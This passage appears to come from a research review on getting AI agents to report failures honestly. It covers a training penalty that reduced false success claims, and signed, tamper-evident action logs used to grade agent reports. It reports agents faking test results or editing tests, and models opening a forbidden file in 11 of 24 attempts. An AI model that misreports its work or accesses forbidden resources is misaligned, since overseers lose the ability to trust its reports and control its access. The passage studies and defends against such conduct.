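| 7B, Countdown | 28.1 | 9.0 | +6.9 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the share of failures admitted. On the shortest-path task, the penalty cut the spread to about 30% of its former level and lowered the share of tasks solved by 8 percentage points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, false claims of success also fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and wrong answers given without comment fell from 21% to 2%.

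Applying the penalty only to the words around the report had no clear effect. The penalty worked only when it also covered the reasoning in failed attempts, which may explain why the smaller model learned less. It preserves the model's earlier behavior, so it can't teach honest reporting to a model that never learned it.

### Checking reports against a record

Both remedies still require a way to check whether a report is true. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) proposes comparing reports with a record that the agent can't alter. The agent can act only through channels that log each command and network request. A separate program signs each entry, so any later change is detectable. After the task, a checker with no network access calculates the reward from the signed record and the final state of the files and services.

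One task asks the agent to write a small library for sorting version numbers. It comes with 17 tests, but correct code can pass only 16, because the last contradicts the written rules. The agent must finish with a short report that names its last test command and states whether the tests passed or failed. The reward checks three things:

- The code works on hidden test cases.
- The agent hasn't changed the tests.
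- The result in the report matches the last recorded run on the final code.

The correct report is therefore "failed". An agent can't earn the reward by printing a fake test summary or by claiming a run that never took place.

Before releasing a task, Ghosh requires honest solutions to score 1 and scripted cheats to score 0. This task has two honest solutions and 22 cheats. In another task, which involves replacing a leaked password-like key, three Claude 5.5 models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts. Grading only the final state would have missed this, but the record showed it every time.

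These tests of existing models show that the record can expose misconduct and that the checker rejects known cheats, but not that a model trained with this reward would remain honest.

The default reward also gives nothing for an honest failure, because it is 1 only if all three checks succeed. An agent that writes faulty code and truthfully reports failing tests gets 0, the same as if it had lied. Ghosh publishes the three scores separately, so a developer could give partial credit for a true report. As with the fallback reward in GracefulRL, the credit would have to be small enough that the agent still tried to write working code.

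Checking a report against a record of actions can't always show whether the report is accurate, either. Like the code check that Kaynar and colleagues tried, it would accept an annual total computed from half a year of sales, unless someone had told the checker that the file was incomplete. A developer who injected the fault can tell the checker, but in ordinary use nobody may know that data is missing.
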